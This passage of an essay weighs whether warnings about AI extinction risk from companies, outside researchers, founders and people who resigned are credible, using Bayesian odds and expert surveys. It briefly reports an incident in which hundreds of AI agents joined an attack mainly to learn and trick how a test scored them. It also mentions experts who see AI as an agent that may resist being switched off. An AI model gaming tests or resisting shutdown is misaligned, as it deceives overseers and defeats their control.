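| Warns about every model | 1 | 1 | 10% | (never silent) |
| Gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 3% |
| Has reason to stay silent | 0.5 | 0.05 | 53% | 6% |

A warning from the speaker who gains by it multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. The odds become 0.167, which is a probability of 0.167 ÷ 1.167, or about 14 per cent. A warning from the speaker with reason to stay silent multiplies the odds by 10. They become 1.11, which is a probability of 1.11 ÷ 2.11, or about 53 per cent. The second speaker's warning is strong evidence because this speaker hardly ever raises a false alarm, despite failing to mention half of all dangerous models.

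Silence can be informative too. If a company that tends to warn people says nothing about a model, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 10 per cent to 3 per cent.

The rule also applies to reassurance. Suppose a chip maker has a 90 per cent chance of calling a dangerous model safe and a 95 per cent chance of calling a harmless one safe. Its reassurance then lowers the probability of danger only from 10 per cent to 9.5 per cent. A listener who thinks these numbers fit the executives who deny the risk should give their denials almost no weight, without concluding that the denials are false.

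Two people can apply the rule correctly and still disagree, because each has to guess how often a company would warn about a harmless model. Someone who already distrusts Anthropic will guess high. But the objection that Anthropic benefits from its warnings is incomplete until the critic says how much more often that benefit leads it to give false ones.

### Researchers outside the companies

Alexander's first reply to people who see a corporate plot is that experts with no link to the big companies are just as concerned as those with one. The unaffiliated experts have less to gain from a false alarm, so under the rule their warnings should count for more.

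His main evidence is a survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In December 2024 the project emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after the project removed those it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The results came out in September 2026. In *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, although 2,778 people had answered its own 2023 survey.

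The researchers estimated the chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median estimate was 10 per cent and their average about 18. Just over half gave at least 10 per cent, and about a quarter gave at least 25. Alexander adds that 72 per cent wanted safety research to be a higher priority.

Nine out of ten people did not reply, and those who were worried may have been more likely to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how much self-selection might matter. Before a Harvard event on the subject, people who had chosen to attend gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among researchers in the 2023 survey. Differences in wording and the two years between the surveys may explain part of the gap.

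The bias would have to be large to change the conclusion. Even if researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be about 34 per cent instead of 51, so a third of the field would still be seriously worried.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey, and Grace later defended its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the project paid people to take part, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. People who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everybody else, so a high turnout among committed safety researchers cannot have produced it. Grace has an obvious interest in defending her own survey, but critics don't have to rely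 on her word, because the peer-reviewed *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the checks for bias, and the project has published a reanalysis with its code.

The survey is much weaker as a forecast. A quarter of respondents put the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* concludes from this that "the field can't agree on anything". The wording of questions also affects the answers. The researchers estimated a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098, and the difference in definitions hardly justifies a gap of 56 years.

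AI Impacts agrees that the numbers are only rough estimates, but argues that they refute the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. That is enough to answer anyone who thinks the companies made the worry up. The numbers don't establish that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, which would require comparing the two groups. The survey can't do this well because frontier companies publish less than they used to and their staff are probably under-represented.

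In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 participants to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, so industry was slightly less worried than academics, the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were a corporate plot. However, only about one in six participants worked in industry, and Field did not separate frontier companies from other employers. Safety researchers, an even smaller group, averaged 1.57.

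A professor with no shares in OpenAI has less reason to raise a false alarm than its executives do, but also knows less about its unreleased models, and both affect how much a warning is worth. The people who took the survey in 2024 also could not have known about the incidents of 2026. A newer poll by the news site Cybernews included only 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 per cent thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8 per cent thought it not plausible at all. Most saw the greatest dangers in how people use AI and how its spread affects society.

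### What the founders said before they had companies

Alexander's second reply is that the executives gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he and Yudkowsky took part in a discussion of how to deal with dangerous superintelligence. The record runs to 62 pages. Amodei cannot have been advertising Anthropic, because neither it nor OpenAI existed yet.

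Amodei's call for coordination in 2026 suited his company, which had reached the front of the race, but he had wanted something like it nine years earlier, before he had a company to protect. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he said he feared that competing developers would neglect safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO, but Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

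The evidence about Altman is weaker because he may already have been thinking about a company of his own when he warned about superhuman machines in February 2015. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he said that such a machine might not care about people "much either way" and could wipe them out while pursuing some other goal. Three months later he wrote to Musk about building AI ahead of Google. That June he joked that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. OpenAI opened ten months after his warning.

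People who use this test should also apply it to those who offer reassurance. Alexander remarks in brackets that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company, but LeCun passes the test as well as Amodei does, because he held his view before the company existed.

The founders' early statements are good evidence that they meant what they said, but much weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. People who believe that AI will decide humanity's future are the most likely to start companies to build it, so several founders would have had early fears whether or not those fears were justified. The same is true of people who join the safety field.

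An early belief also doesn't explain why an executive stresses it in some years and not in others. Altman sounded much calmer in late 2023 and 2024 than he had in 2015, and by 2026 he was warning again. He may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, or said whatever helped OpenAI at the time.

The median researcher's estimate of the risk rose from 5 to 10 per cent between the surveys of October 2023 and December 2024, roughly the period in which Altman became calmer. If new evidence had reassured him, it would be odd for it to have worried so many researchers who didn't run OpenAI. Fear of regulation is a more natural explanation for his calm, though he could have had private reasons for optimism.

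His renewed alarm in 2026 looks different, because others also became more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. The attack on Hugging Face had given everyone a new reason to worry.

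### What resignations prove

Some people have risked or given up money to issue a warning. Alexander describes how Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. The evidence of his sincerity is what he expected to lose when he refused. The same promise makes the silence of other former employees hard to interpret, since someone who signed it might be unworried or might only be keeping the promise.

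Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up shares worth millions. Hinton worked for Google until 2023, so he belongs with the people who resigned, although Alexander counts him among the experts with no link to a major AI company. That makes Hinton's case stronger, because he gave up a position in order to speak.

Leaving can also bring attention and a sense of purpose. The post in which Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" had 24 million views within two days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Kokotajlo and Christiano both later founded non-profits concerned with the dangers of AI. But few people would give up $2 million for these rewards without believing their own warning.

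Coxon's most useful testimony is about executives, who he wrote choose words for the press that "sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, the companies understate their fears in public, which would count against the claim that they use fear as advertising. Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, supported his main point: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Neither counted the colleagues who disagree. Nobody knows how many employees left for a better salary or stay because they think the danger is small, and these people have less reason to post about it.

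Even perfect proof of a speaker's sincerity has limited value, because sincere people can be wrong. Suppose that a researcher always says exactly what he believes. If AI is dangerous, he has an 80 per cent chance of coming to believe so. If it isn't, the chance is still 40 per cent, because his colleagues and his hopes for an important career push him towards that belief. His warning therefore doubles the odds that AI is dangerous, raising a listener's probability from 10 per cent to 18. Even a resignation that removed every doubt about his honesty could not raise it further. The speaker in the earlier table whose warning raised the probability to 53 per cent had to be both honest and very rarely mistaken.

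Motivated reasoning makes such mistakes more likely, both for people who stay at AI companies and for people who leave. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed proper government oversight. Both may be sincere, but Nanda's belief allows him to keep his job, and Ladish's supports his decision to leave.

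### How many independent witnesses are there?

Alexander's case relies on the number of experts who are worried, but that number matters only if the experts reached their opinions separately. Suppose ten people each gain a little by warning, like the speaker in the table whose warning multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. If all ten warn independently, together they multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, which raises the probability of danger from 10 per cent to 87 per cent. If nine of them are repeating the tenth, the probability rises only to 14 per cent.

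Experts on AI risk fall between these extremes. When Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts, the most pessimistic answers, between 60 and 80 per cent, came from three mathematics professors at the same university, Chalmers in Gothenburg (Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*). They may have examined the subject more carefully than the rest, or convinced one another. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came through a single fellowship programme. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and admits that its sample is not representative.

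A shared culture can also determine what people are willing to criticise. *What just happened?*, a post on LessWrong, says that people who worry about AI risk hardly ever criticised the companies building AGI until recently. It names Alexander's early objection to OpenAI as a rare exception, which gives him some claim to independence. If the post is right, outside experts were closer to the companies, and so less independent as judges of Anthropic, than their employers' names suggest, but the post does not show that they invented the danger.

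Field found that the experts fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a tool that people can simply switch off and those who see it as an agent that may resist. The least worried participants also knew the least about ideas from safety research. Field takes this as a sign that safety researchers need to explain their work better. It could equally be that only people who are already worried bother to read the literature.

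AI Impacts' 2023 survey provides the best answer to the charge that estimates of AI risk reflect a shared culture, since even researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median estimate of 5 per cent. They can't have absorbed the beliefs of a community they had barely met. But their estimates are also less reliable, because someone who has hardly thought about a question is unlikely to answer it well.

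### Checks that do not depend on trust

An outside evaluation helps because other people can observe the results instead of relying on the company's word. Once the AI Security Institute had tested Claude Mythos, for example, it no longer mattered whether Anthropic wanted to frighten anyone.

METR and Redwood Research did something similar for accidents when, at OpenAI's invitation, they investigated what the agents had done in the attack on Hugging Face. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and how to trick it. People still disagree about what the findings mean, but they no longer have to rely on OpenAI's description of what happened. They do have to trust the investigators, and OpenAI's changes to the report are a reason to publish the evidence itself, as far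 as is safe.

Readers can check a dated forecast without knowing the forecaster's motives. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for specific predictions about AI and later measures their accuracy, according to a *Bloomberg* article carried by Insider.gr. Forecasters who exaggerate the danger to attract attention will score worse, as will those who play it down to please an employer.

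The exact date of a forecast matters and is easily misreported. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", while Hubinger gave a chance of more than 10 per cent within the next ten years. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) combines the two into a chance of more than 10 per cent "this decade". That brings Hubinger's deadline forward by about six years and would make him look wrong long before his ten years had passed.

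Forecasts of extinction are hard to check against outcomes, since nobody would be left to score them if they came true. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 per cent. The title of Irving (2026) is *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*. If he is right, waiting for proof would be fatal. Humanity's survival wouldn't prove his estimate wrong, because the estimate leaves about an even chance of it.

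In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over the five years to late 2030. The experts estimated that, if companies and governments took no new precautions, 18 of the risks each had at least a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and the other six each had more than a 5 per cent chance. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. The experts could see one another's anonymous answers between rounds, so their final estimates were not independent.

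Added together, those chances imply at least two catastrophes by late 2030 on average (18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1), though a single event might count under several of the 24 headings. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Anyone who suspects the bank's motives can still check the estimates against the deaths and financial losses recorded by 2030. If there has been no catastrophe by then and precautions have hardly changed, the experts' estimates were probably too high.
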